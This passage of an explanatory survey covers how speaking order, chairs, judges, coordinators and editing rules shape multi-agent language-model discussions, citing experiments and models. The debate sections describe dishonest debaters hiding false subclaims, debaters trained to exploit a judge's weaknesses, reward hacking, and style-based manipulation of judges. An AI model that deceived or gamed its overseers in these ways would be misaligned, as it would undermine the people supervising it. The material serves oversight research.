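| 40 wrong, then 20 correct | 78% right | 96% right | 68% right |
| 40 wrong, then 40 correct | 94% right | 100% right | 78% right |

Twenty late answers were enough to overturn an earlier majority of forty, and it made little difference whether the late answers were right or wrong. After reading a correct answer, a wrong one and another correct one, the model was right at least 94% of the time on each of the three questions. Adding just one more wrong answer lowered the rate to 4%, 60% and 20%.

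These are extreme results from three questions and a small, older model. When Batra and colleagues moved messages around in the prompts of newer small models, position had almost no effect, but their agents read only a few messages at a time. The two results may differ because of the models, the length of the prompts or both. Developers should therefore measure the effect in their own systems before relying on either result.

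### Speaking early and standing late

Speaking early and having an answer appear late in a prompt are separate advantages. An agent that speaks early can change what the others write. An answer near the end of a prompt can receive more weight from the reader, regardless of who wrote it or when. Zhang and colleagues reordered answers that the agents had already written, so an answer's position could affect only how readers weighed it.

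In Xu and colleagues' experiment, speaking last could both help and hurt the stronger agent. When it closed a round, its message was the most recent one for the next speaker, which should have helped it. But by then it had often dropped its own answer and copied another, so the late position favoured the copied answer. The 21-point loss already includes any benefit from speaking last.

None of these published results separates the two effects in the same models. An experimenter could separate them by running a sequential discussion, then shuffling the finished messages before a new agent reads them. Any change in that agent's response due to the shuffling would come from position alone.

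### Why GPT-4.1 was both rigid and conforming

Sachdeva and van Nuenen used moral dilemmas that have no correct answer, so they could measure how speaking order changed verdicts but not whether it improved them.

In simultaneous rounds, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet often did. In sequential rounds, GPT-4.1 usually deferred to Claude if it spoke second. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed within the first round in nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66% when neither could see the other's verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, they agreed in only about 40%, so Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 less often after reading its verdict than when answering without seeing it.

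To explain this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a model that gives each possible verdict *v* a score:

score of *v* = general preference + dilemma effect + *α* × (1 if *v* was the agent's own last verdict) + *γ*₁ × (earlier-round verdicts for *v*) + *γ*₂ × (verdicts for *v* so far in this round)

The probability of each verdict is proportional to *e* raised to its score. The general preference captures how often a language model picks that verdict overall, and the dilemma effect captures how well the verdict suits the case. Inertia, *α*, measures how strongly an agent repeats itself. The two conformity terms, *γ*₁ and *γ*₂, measure how strongly it follows verdicts from earlier rounds and from the current round. Raising *e* to the power of each term gives the factor by which it multiplies the odds of a verdict:

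| Agent's model | Its own last verdict | Each verdict from an earlier round | Each verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

In a hypothetical dilemma, GPT-4.1 on its own would prefer verdict X to verdict Y by odds of 4 to 1, and its partner chooses Y. In a simultaneous discussion, GPT-4.1 will probably open with X before it sees the partner's verdict. If it does, its odds of choosing X again in the next round are 4 × 8.31 ÷ 1.30, or about 26 to 1, a probability of 96%. If it instead speaks second in a sequential round, it has no verdict of its own to repeat, and its odds of choosing X are 4 ÷ 9.20, a probability of 30%.

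GPT-4.1 thus tended to stay with the first verdict it encountered, which was its own in simultaneous rounds and the opening speaker's in sequential rounds.

The pattern varies between models. In a separate set of discussions, DeepSeek-V3.2 had even more inertia than GPT-4.1, and each time another agent gave a verdict earlier in the same round, DeepSeek's odds of choosing that verdict halved. In three-way sequential discussions, an agent's position relative to a particular neighbour also mattered. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude spoke last, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with GPT-4.1's usual verdict, that only the other party was at fault. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

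The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact factors. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added more terms to their equation, the factors changed in size, but the differences between models largely remained. With a prompt to value agreement as much as correctness, all three models revised more often, but GPT-4.1 was still the least flexible in simultaneous rounds. All three models are from 2025, and each experiment ran only once.

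### Advantages of waiting

Speaking first can be a disadvantage when agents hold private information. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao et al., 2026) tested this with five agents that scheduled meetings for different people. Each agent could see only its own calendar, and each meeting involved three of the five. The tests used seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

After each round, Zou and colleagues asked the agents how their beliefs about one another's calendars had changed. A change towards the truth counted as a leak. Beyond an allowance for necessary communication, the first speaker leaked the equivalent of 4.71 calendar slots per meeting, and later speakers leaked 3.78. Speaking first brought no measurable benefit. Avoidable disruption to the user's calendar was about the same for first and later speakers (1.84 and 1.86), perhaps because everyone in this task wanted to find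 a slot that worked.

Waiting can also improve an agent's reputation. *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq, 2018) simulates groups of three people who estimate a quantity together. Whenever one person speaks, the others move their estimates part of the way towards the speaker's.

This rule alone gives early speakers an advantage. If each member of a group of three speaks once and listeners always move halfway towards the speaker's estimate, the first speaker's starting estimate makes up 54% of the group's final average, the second's 29% and the third's 17%. The third speaker has moved towards the others twice before speaking, so the estimate it shares reflects little of its starting one.

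In a simulation by Moussaïd and colleagues, the advantage of speaking first can reverse over repeated discussions. The simulated people give more weight to those whose first spoken estimate turned out to be accurate. A late speaker's estimate already includes what the others have said, so that person looks more skilled than they are and gains influence in later discussions. Although this is a simulation result rather than a finding about real groups, it is relevant to AI systems that record each agent's accuracy. Such a system should score the answers agents gave privately before the discussion, or it will reward agents for speaking late.

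### Random orders, simultaneous rounds and self-chosen turns

A random speaking order stops one agent from always having the best position and makes it harder for an adversarial agent to plan around its turn. Within a single discussion, though, whichever agent gets the best position still has an advantage. In the cascade example, the group is right 63.7% of the time on average when the adversarial agent's position is random, compared with 54.9% when that agent speaks first and 65.2% when all agents vote at once. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between fixed and random orders, as one would expect when the fixed order is unrelated to who is right.

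If a developer knows which agent is best informed, a random speaking order can waste that knowledge. In the hospital experiment by Wang and colleagues, groups were less accurate with a random order than with a fixed one. A random order can also be less accurate than letting a chair pick the speakers, provided that the chair can tell who knows most.

In simultaneous rounds, every agent commits to a first answer before reading the others', so the other agents' answers can't influence it. Influence can still be unequal in later rounds. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment, the simultaneous format favoured GPT-4.1, the model least likely to revise its answers. Under that format, 9% to 17% of two-agent discussions also failed to reach agreement after four rounds. And because agents still read one another's answers in some order, the answer read last may still have an advantage. Software can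 spread that advantage evenly by shuffling the answers separately for each agent.

Agents can also choose their own turns. In *Interruptible Multi-Agent Debate* (Kimura, Fukuda and colleagues, 2026), a speaker's message appears one sentence at a time. After each sentence, every listener decides whether to keep listening or interrupt, and rates the urgency of speaking from 0 to 9. The most urgent request wins, with ties settled at random, and the software discards the rest of the interrupted message. The aim is to let an agent correct a false premise before others have read a long argument built on it. The discussion ends when the group has used up a shared allowance of text, and the majority answer becomes the final answer.

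Kimura and colleagues tested this on 1,000 general-knowledge questions with groups of three that initially disagreed. When one member began with the correct answer, the group ended up right 49.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% and 43.7% under two other procedures. When two members began with it, the group ended up right 79.2% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 73.8%. Interruptions improved listeners' answers more often than they worsened them.

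A majority vote on the starting answers is a harder baseline to beat. It would have been right whenever two agents started with the correct answer, while discussion got about a fifth of those cases wrong. But discussion corrected half of the cases in which only one agent started out right. At these rates, discussion beats a vote only if the lone agent is right in at least 30% of two-to-one splits. If the agents' errors are independent, this happens when each agent alone is right less than about 70% of the time.

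The protocol also relies on agents to rate their own urgency. The prompt instructs them to raise the rating when they can correct an error or when they disagree with the apparent majority, which helps a lone agent with the right answer get a chance to speak. But an agent that always reports a 9 will win or tie every contest for the floor, and each sentence it speaks leaves less text for the others to reply. Limiting each agent's share of the text would reduce this advantage.

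## What happens when one agent chairs the discussion or judges it?

A protocol can also let one agent, the chair, choose who speaks. The same agent may summarise the discussion, combine the other agents' work into one result, and settle disagreements. A capable chair can use each of these powers to keep other agents' mistakes out of the result, but its own mistakes get through because no other agent checks for them.

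### How much the powers are worth

Suppose a sixth agent joins the five independent agents from earlier sections, who are each right 70% of the time and whose majority vote is right 83.7% of the time. The sixth agent sees the five answers and uses its power to push the one it believes in. If it can silence two agents before the vote, its preferred answer wins whenever at least two of the five gave it. If it can pick one of the five answers as the group's answer, its preferred answer wins whenever at least one agent gave it.

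| Power of the sixth agent | Accuracy if it always favours A (correct) | Accuracy if it always favours B | How often it must be right to match a plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence two agents before the vote | 96.9% | 52.8% | 70% |
| Choose one of the five answers | 99.8% | 16.8% | 81% |
| Write the group's answer itself | 100% | 0% | 84% |

The last column assumes that the sixth agent's errors are independent of the others'. A chair that silences its opponents improves the group's result if it is more reliable than an ordinary member, but a judge that can decide as it likes improves the result only if it is more reliable than the whole group's vote.

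The power to summarise is harder to show in such a table, because a summariser removes arguments and leaves the agents in place. If a decision needs five facts and a summary keeps each one independently with a probability of 90%, all five reach the readers only 59% of the time. But an agent that controls messages can also be effective at filtering out errors. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, added an "inspector" that intercepted every message and corrected errors before passing it on. In a chain of three GPT-3.5 roles that wrote programs, one faulty coder cut the share of problems solved from 76.2% to 43.3% or 40.9%, depending on how the experimenters introduced the errors. The inspector raised these figures to 74.4% and 67.7% respectively. They tested only an honest inspector, and a faulty one could have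 altered every message in the group.

### A judge that reorders and silences speakers

The first section described a protocol in which a judge model reorders the agents and silences the lowest-ranked one. This protocol tests the power over turns. Zargari Marandi had three agents forecast how a news event would affect a measure of US inflation. The agents ran on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and gpt-oss-20b, and the judge was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The discussion had two rounds, and agents that the judge scored higher in the first were more likely to speak early in the second.

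The main measure was how far the forecasts moved together:

convergence = 1 − (variance of the last round's forecasts ÷ variance of the first round's forecasts)

Over 100 matched runs, the average was 0.647 with the ranking judge and 0.359 under the same rules without the ranking. Agents that never saw one another's messages still averaged 0.325, because negative values count as zero and so random variation alone gives a positive average. Discussion without the judge therefore produced hardly more agreement than no discussion.

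Part of the judge's effect may come from removing a forecast. If the silenced agent was the outlier and its forecast is left out of the last round, the spread shrinks even if no agent changes its forecast. Zargari Marandi didn't measure accuracy, so closer agreement may not mean better forecasts. The judge was tested on only five pairs of comments, in which it had to prefer a relevant comment to an irrelevant one. In one pair, the irrelevant comment was about hiking and holiday photos. Passing such an easy test is little evidence that a judge can pick the weakest of three serious forecasts, especially when one of the agents it may silence runs on a much larger model.

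### Do coordinators contain errors?

A coordinator hands out the work and combines the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget.

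| Arrangement | Error factor in the logs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Peers in discussion | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator and workers | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, workers and some peer contact | 5.1 | 45.2% |

The error factors of 17.2 and 4.4 are estimates, taken from logs of the agents' steps, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They don't count wrong results, so the gap between them is weaker evidence for coordinators than it looks. The independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and the coordinated group failed 53.7%, a rate only about 1.2 times as high for the independent agents. The error factor also had no significant effect on success in Kim and colleagues' statistical model once they accounted for other features of the groups.

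The independent agents were also a weak baseline, because the software joined their outputs without a vote or any comparison. The gap therefore shows the value of checking the work. Peer agents that checked one another's work completed slightly more tasks than a group with a coordinator.

The effect of a coordinator depends heavily on its plan, which average results don't show. In financial analysis, one worker could read news, another company filings and a third study the effects on operations, and the coordinator merged their findings. Success rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for the coordinated group. In a planning test set in Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the material and finished. In the coordinated group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see,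 and only the third did necessary work. The coordinator had divided a task that didn't need dividing, though the workers made no errors.

An honest coordinator's ability seems to matter less than its position suggests. On the web-research tasks, teams with strong workers and a weak coordinator did better than teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers, in all three companies' model families. With Anthropic's models, strong workers with a weak coordinator also beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. These results come from only one set of tasks, though, and most of the difficulty in those tasks probably lies in the searching.

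Huang and colleagues tested how a faulty agent affects a group. They made one agent at a time produce hidden errors in six existing systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and scored the results out of 100 on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. Scores fell by an average of 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones, where agents exchange messages as equals, and 23.7 in chains. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchies to the agent at the top, which saw several versions of the answer and could set the faulty one aside. The six systems differ in many other ways, so their structure may not explain the whole gap.

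In those tests the faulty agent was always a worker. When Huang and colleagues corrupted agents higher up, the damage was greater:

| System | No faulty agent | Faulty worker | Faulty instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel (one agent instructs, one carries out) | 62.2% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| MetaGPT (a simulated software company) | 50.0% | 26.8% | 22.0% |

These are percentages of 164 programming problems, so each gap of four or five points is seven or eight problems. A hierarchical system tested on 50 mathematics problems showed a larger but less consistent gap. It scored 14% with a faulty solver and critic, and 2% with a faulty solver and planner. When the experimenters introduced the errors differently, the scores were 14% and 12%, a difference of one problem. In every comparison, the hierarchy protected the group less from a faulty agent giving the instructions than from faulty workers.

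### Choosing the best of five drafts

*DeliberationBench* (Kaushal and Singh, 2026) compared four ways of choosing one of several drafts on 270 questions, each run three times. Five small models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote the drafts. In the baseline, GPT-4o read all five and chose the best. The other methods were a blind ranking by GPT-4o mini, scoring against a list of criteria, and a debate in which five agents each defended one draft before GPT-4o picked a winner.

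The direct choice won 82.5% of the time, the debate 13.8%, the blind ranking 3.2% and the scoring 0.6%. The debate also used about 2.5 times as much text as the direct choice. Kaushal and Singh suggest that information gets lost when intermediate agents digest the drafts, and that a debate may reward persuasiveness over accuracy.

The result is much less decisive than it looks, because GPT-4o also graded the contest. In effect, it was asked whether it still preferred the draft it had already chosen, while the blind ranking relied on a weaker model's choice. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeated the grading, it agreed with GPT-4o in 68.4% of cases. The four win rates add up to about 100%, which suggests they are shares of a single contest, but Kaushal and Singh don't explain how they counted cases where two methods returned the same draft. They had a researched reference answer for every question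 but report no accuracy scores.

The baseline and the debate can still be compared in one respect, because GPT-4o made the final choice in both. Hearing the advocates must often have led it to choose a draft that it would not have picked by reading the five side by side. It is unclear whether the advocates misled or informed it.

### Why opposition might expose lies

Judged debate is meant for cases where the debaters know more than the judge, so the judge can't simply compare their answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than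 to refute a lie".

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each picks the reply that most damages the other's case, so the judge follows a single line of argument instead of an enormous tree of points and counterpoints.

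An example shows how this saves the judge work. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says there are four from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims two primes from 8 to 11, where there is only one. Bob challenges that, and she claims that one of 8 and 9 is prime. At the last split she has to say which, and she picks 9. The judge only has to add small numbers and check whether 9 is prime. For a billion numbers, thirty splits are enough.

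Irving and colleagues put this in the terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let *H* be a judge that can do only quick calculations. In a debate on question *q* with one statement from each side, Alice wins if

there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge working alone can settle only problems it can solve in polynomial time.

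The proof assumes perfect play and a judge that never errs on the last step. Outside mathematics, the argument also requires that both debaters can find the best reply, that anything they quote to the judge is genuine, and that the debate runs until one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. A judge may feel ready to decide before hearing a reply that would correct the verdict. In their own small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

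### Arguments too long to check

In the prime example, Bob always knows which half of the count is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses debates in which the opponent doesn't know where the error is. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, one of which is false. The opponent may know that one is false but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If there are 1,000 subclaims and the opponent has to guess which one is false, the dishonest debater will nearly always avoid being caught.

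The 2018 argument had a related weakness, since it assumed that an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of computing steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest opponent with exponentially more computation. They also extended the method to AI systems that behave randomly.

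In the prover–estimator proposal, one agent, the prover, still breaks the question into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw and only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a subclaim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and defend that in the next round. In the example, an estimator that doesn't know where the flaw is could give each of the 1,000 subclaims a probability of 99.9%. If the subclaims are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion is then only 37% likely. The estimator has cast doubt on the argument without locating the error, and a prover that can't locate it either has trouble showing that any one estimate is wrong.

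This protocol works fully only for stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusion doesn't flip when the probabilities change slightly. If an argument isn't stable, an honest prover may fail to establish something true. An honest estimator can still defeat any false argument, so the protocol becomes less useful but no less safe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the protocol as progress on the problem and continues the search for debate rules with provable guarantees. All of these results are theorems about idealised debaters and judges.

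### What experiments with judges have found

Debate between language models first showed encouraging results when the judge lacked the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and others, the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and debates between stronger models helped weaker judges find the right answer. In the same year, Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. The gains were smaller, and debate didn't reliably beat a judge that answered the question itself. Part of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters finding and quoting the right passage.

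Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate does help a judge that sees everything. A stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution, a critic of equal strength agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. The score averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones.

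| Debater | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge did much less checking after hearing from the critic, treating its disagreement as evidence in itself. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but like the first table in this section, they suggest that a judge's performance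 is limited by what it can verify.

Irving and colleagues intended the judges to be people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on scientific and technical topics that few people know well. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants instead questioned a single expert, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the debate readers started lower, it is fairer to compare the final scores, which differ by about nine percentage points.

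The same debates did little to help most AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### What a dishonest debater gains from skill, timing and style

Greater debating skill doesn't necessarily favour the dishonest side. In the 2024 experiments by Khan and others, making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, presumably because the honest side improved as well. A judge is more likely to be misled when the opponent is missing or weak, or when training teaches the debaters that particular judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training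 through debate made models less prone to reward hacking (earning high scores without doing the task properly), but lists making judges harder to exploit as future work.

In the holiday example, whoever speaks last wins. The judge picks Bali if the debate stops after the opening answers, Alaska if it stops one statement later, and Bali again if it stops after the next. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges can favour the second speaker. They also swapped the order in which judges read the arguments, as Khan and others did. These precautions keep the advantage of speaking last out of the results, so we can't use the results to measure it. Elasky and colleagues found that removing all rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judge, but their debaters also wrote simultaneously, so neither side had the last word even with rebuttals.

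*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the judge's biases. In the study, 369 people each read one debate between AI agents about who was guilty in a detective story. In most debates, the experimenters rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, heavier in jargon, reliant on fallacies or anchored on an early framing, without changing the facts of the case. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), which would turn an even split into roughly 59 to 41.

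The four styles had similar estimated effects, from about 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. These estimates may also be too high for ordinary debates, since Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. In a real debate, the honest side could use the same styles and perhaps cancel the advantage, but then both sides would be using style to sway the judge.

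When there are several judges, each one's bias has less effect on the verdict. When Carro and colleagues combined their human participants' verdicts by confidence-weighted vote, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy. With panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, half of them prompted to start from a false belief about the topic, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When these panels discussed without having to agree, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, and discussion among seven such judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

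## Who shapes a text that several agents edit?

In joint editing, agents change the draft, whereas a judge that picks one of five drafts leaves them all unchanged. Often nobody makes a separate decision at the end, so the group's decision is the text as it stands when the editing stops.

### From the first draft to the last edit

Suppose five agents write a data policy that sets how many days a company keeps its customers' records. Agent 1 writes the first draft and puts in a number. Drafting gives it influence because the other agents respond to its draft, as agents did to the first solution in Kaesberg and colleagues' discussions. Agent 1 also decides what to leave out, and a missing clause may be harder to notice than a wrong number.

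The protocol then has to specify who may change the sentence. If all five agents can, agent 1's number lasts only until another agent changes it. If only agent 1 can, the others have to persuade it to make changes, and it controls how their objections enter the text.

When edits apply immediately, an agent that edits often and quickly has an advantage, because the others must notice a change before they can undo it. When edits need approval, the approver gains influence because it can block any change, and it gains even more if it can also rewrite the change.

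Two agents may also change the sentence at the same time, one to 30 days and the other to 90. Software that keeps the later edit favours the agent that saves last, while software that rejects the second edit favours the one that saves first. If the software keeps both edits, the policy contradicts itself, and whoever later corrects it chooses the number.

If editing stops at a known time and edits take effect immediately, an agent that saves just before the deadline can set the number before anyone else can respond. A final vote on the whole text reduces that advantage, but the agents' votes then depend on what happens if they reject the text.

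### What a drafter can get past a vote

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a drafter, such as a school superintendent, who proposes one budget to voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and a fixed fallback applies if they reject it.

In the data policy, suppose the current rule is 20 days. The five agents would ideally choose 30, 40, 50, 60 and 90 days, and each prefers numbers closer to its ideal. The agent that wants 90 writes the draft. The median agent, at 50, is 30 days away from the current rule, so it will accept anything up to 30 days away on the other side (assuming that it approves when it is indifferent):

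highest number that passes = 2 × median − status quo = 2 × 50 − 20 = 80

The drafter proposes 80 days and wins three votes to two. If any agent can amend the draft, one of them can propose 50, which beats 80 four votes to one. No other number can beat 50. Allowing amendments therefore moves the result by 30 days, even though the agents' preferences haven't changed.

Romer and Rosenthal show that the drafter gains more when the fallback is worse for the voters. If the current rule is 40 days, the drafter can pass only 60, but if it is zero, the drafter can pass the full 90. In an example from Lupia's (2004) lecture slides on the model, the voter wants 5, the fallback is 4, and the drafter, who wants 9, gets only 6. AI reviewers face a bad fallback when rejecting a draft means missing a deadline or leaving a program broken, so they may have to accept a draft they dislike.

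A drafter that can keep proposing changes may do better still. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, prove that such a drafter gets its favourite outcome whatever the starting text, even if the voters foresee its later proposals. The proof requires a rich set of alternatives, such as the many ways to divide a budget. It doesn't cover the choice of a single number. For example, once the policy says 50 days, no majority will vote to move it towards 90.

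David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of dividing a prize in 1989. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the group votes on it without amendments. If a majority rejects it, the group draws a new proposer. With five members and no cost of delay, each member can expect 20% on average if the proposal fails, because all have the same chance of proposing next. The proposer therefore needs to give only two others 20% each. It gives the remaining two nothing and keeps 60%. *Baron Ferejohn (1989)*, a set of notes on the model, gives the general formula:

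proposer's share = 1 − *δ* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*

Here *n* is the number of members and *δ* is the fraction of the prize's value that remains after a round of delay. If a fifth of the value disappears each round, *δ* is 0.8 and the proposer keeps 68%.

People use this power less than the model predicts. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer, 2002) reports an experiment in which groups of five divided $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed round. The model predicts that a proposer facing no amendments will keep $17. After some practice, proposers kept $9 to $10 without amendments and $6 to $7 when others could amend. Voters almost always accepted $5 or more, so a proposer could probably have kept about $15.

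Amendments protected members whom the proposer would otherwise have left out. In the last five elections of each session, 65.3% of proposals gave two members almost nothing when amendments were not allowed, compared with 4.0% when they were. But amendments also slowed decisions, as 25.5% of elections with amendments needed more than one round, compared with 3.6% without.

A group can also vote on each paragraph separately. Finanser and Talmon (2025), in *A Dynamic Approach to Collaborative Document Writing*, study documents in which agents can propose paragraphs and vote for or against them at any time. They measure an agent's satisfaction as the share of its votes that match the outcome. A voting rule that maximises total satisfaction has to divide each agent's vote by the number of paragraphs that agent voted on.

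This can give a single agent a lot of power. If four agents approve the same five paragraphs, each adds 1/5 to every paragraph's support, so each paragraph gets 0.8 in total. A fifth agent that votes only against one of these paragraphs casts a full vote against it, which outweighs the 0.8 and keeps it out. Finanser and Talmon also prove that no rule can both maximise satisfaction and guarantee that the document settles. They therefore study rules that become stricter over time, which should make it harder for late proposals to get in.

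### Why text survives on Wikipedia

Wikipedia applies most edits immediately and lets other editors undo them, so an edit has lasting influence only if others leave it alone. In *A Jury of Your Peers*, Halfaker, Kittur and colleagues (2009) analysed about 1.4 million revisions by registered editors from a January 2008 copy of the English Wikipedia. They looked for features that predicted a revert, an edit that restores an earlier version.

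Edits were more likely to be reverted if they removed words that had survived for a long time, or words by several editors who had worked on the article or its discussion page in the previous two weeks. In a statistical model, the odds of a revert rose by about 18% with each standard deviation increase in the age of the removed words, and by about 26% with each standard deviation increase in the number of active editors affected.

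Long-surviving words may be better, so their protection could mean that the process works. The effect of removing active editors' words is harder to justify, because it was equally strong for experienced editors with good records. Halfaker and colleagues interpret it as a sense of ownership, which Wikipedia's policies discourage. But the study was observational, and edits that remove several active editors' words may also be more controversial in ways the model doesn't account for. Batra and colleagues found that language-model agents favour text labelled as their own, so these agents could show a similar bias.

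Experienced editors had fewer of their edits reverted, but mainly because editors with many reverts tended to leave. Among those who stayed for at least a year, their revert rate hardly fell over time. An AI agent won't become discouraged and leave, so attrition won't remove disruptive agents from a shared workspace.

Wikipedia also has a rule against winning by persistence. An editor may not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours, with exceptions such as removing obvious vandalism. Suppose an editor adds a sentence and one opponent removes it. Each removal and each restoration counts as a revert, so if both use all three, the opponent runs out first and the sentence stays. Two opponents have six reverts between them and can remove the sentence again after the first editor has run out.

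The limit therefore favours the side with more people over the most persistent individual, at least for a day. Administrators can also block people who keep reverting but stay within the limit. The limit applies to all of a person's accounts combined. As with votes, a similar limit for AI agents would have to apply to each owner instead of each agent.

### When coding agents edit at the same time

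*AgentRoom* (Cho and Lee, 2026) compared ways of combining the work of two coding agents. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and wrote a financial ledger program of at least 15 files. A language model scored the programs from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in separate copies, later version of a file wins | 0.456 | 12 |
| Two agents in a shared workspace, edits merged | 0.575 | 11 |
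| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
| The same, with tools to claim files and exchange messages | 0.669 | 14 |

When the later version was kept based on its timestamp alone, one agent's main server file silently replaced the other's. The pairs did worse on average than a single agent.

The shared workspace used a conflict-free replicated data type, a way of storing text so that separate copies can take edits at the same time and still end up identical. This preserves both agents' insertions, but it can't make them compatible. If the agents define the same function in two different ways, both definitions survive and the program may not run. *CodeCRDT* (2025) describes a system whose agents coordinate by watching such a document. Cho and Lee cite a rate of 5% to 10% for these conflicts of meaning in that system. It was up to 21% faster than agents working in sequence on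 some tasks and up to 39% slower on others.

Claims prevent most collisions by reserving a file for the first agent that asks for it. If *N* agents each pick one of *K* files at random, the chance that at least two pick the same file is:

collision probability = 1 − (1 − 1/*K*) × (1 − 2/*K*) × … × (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

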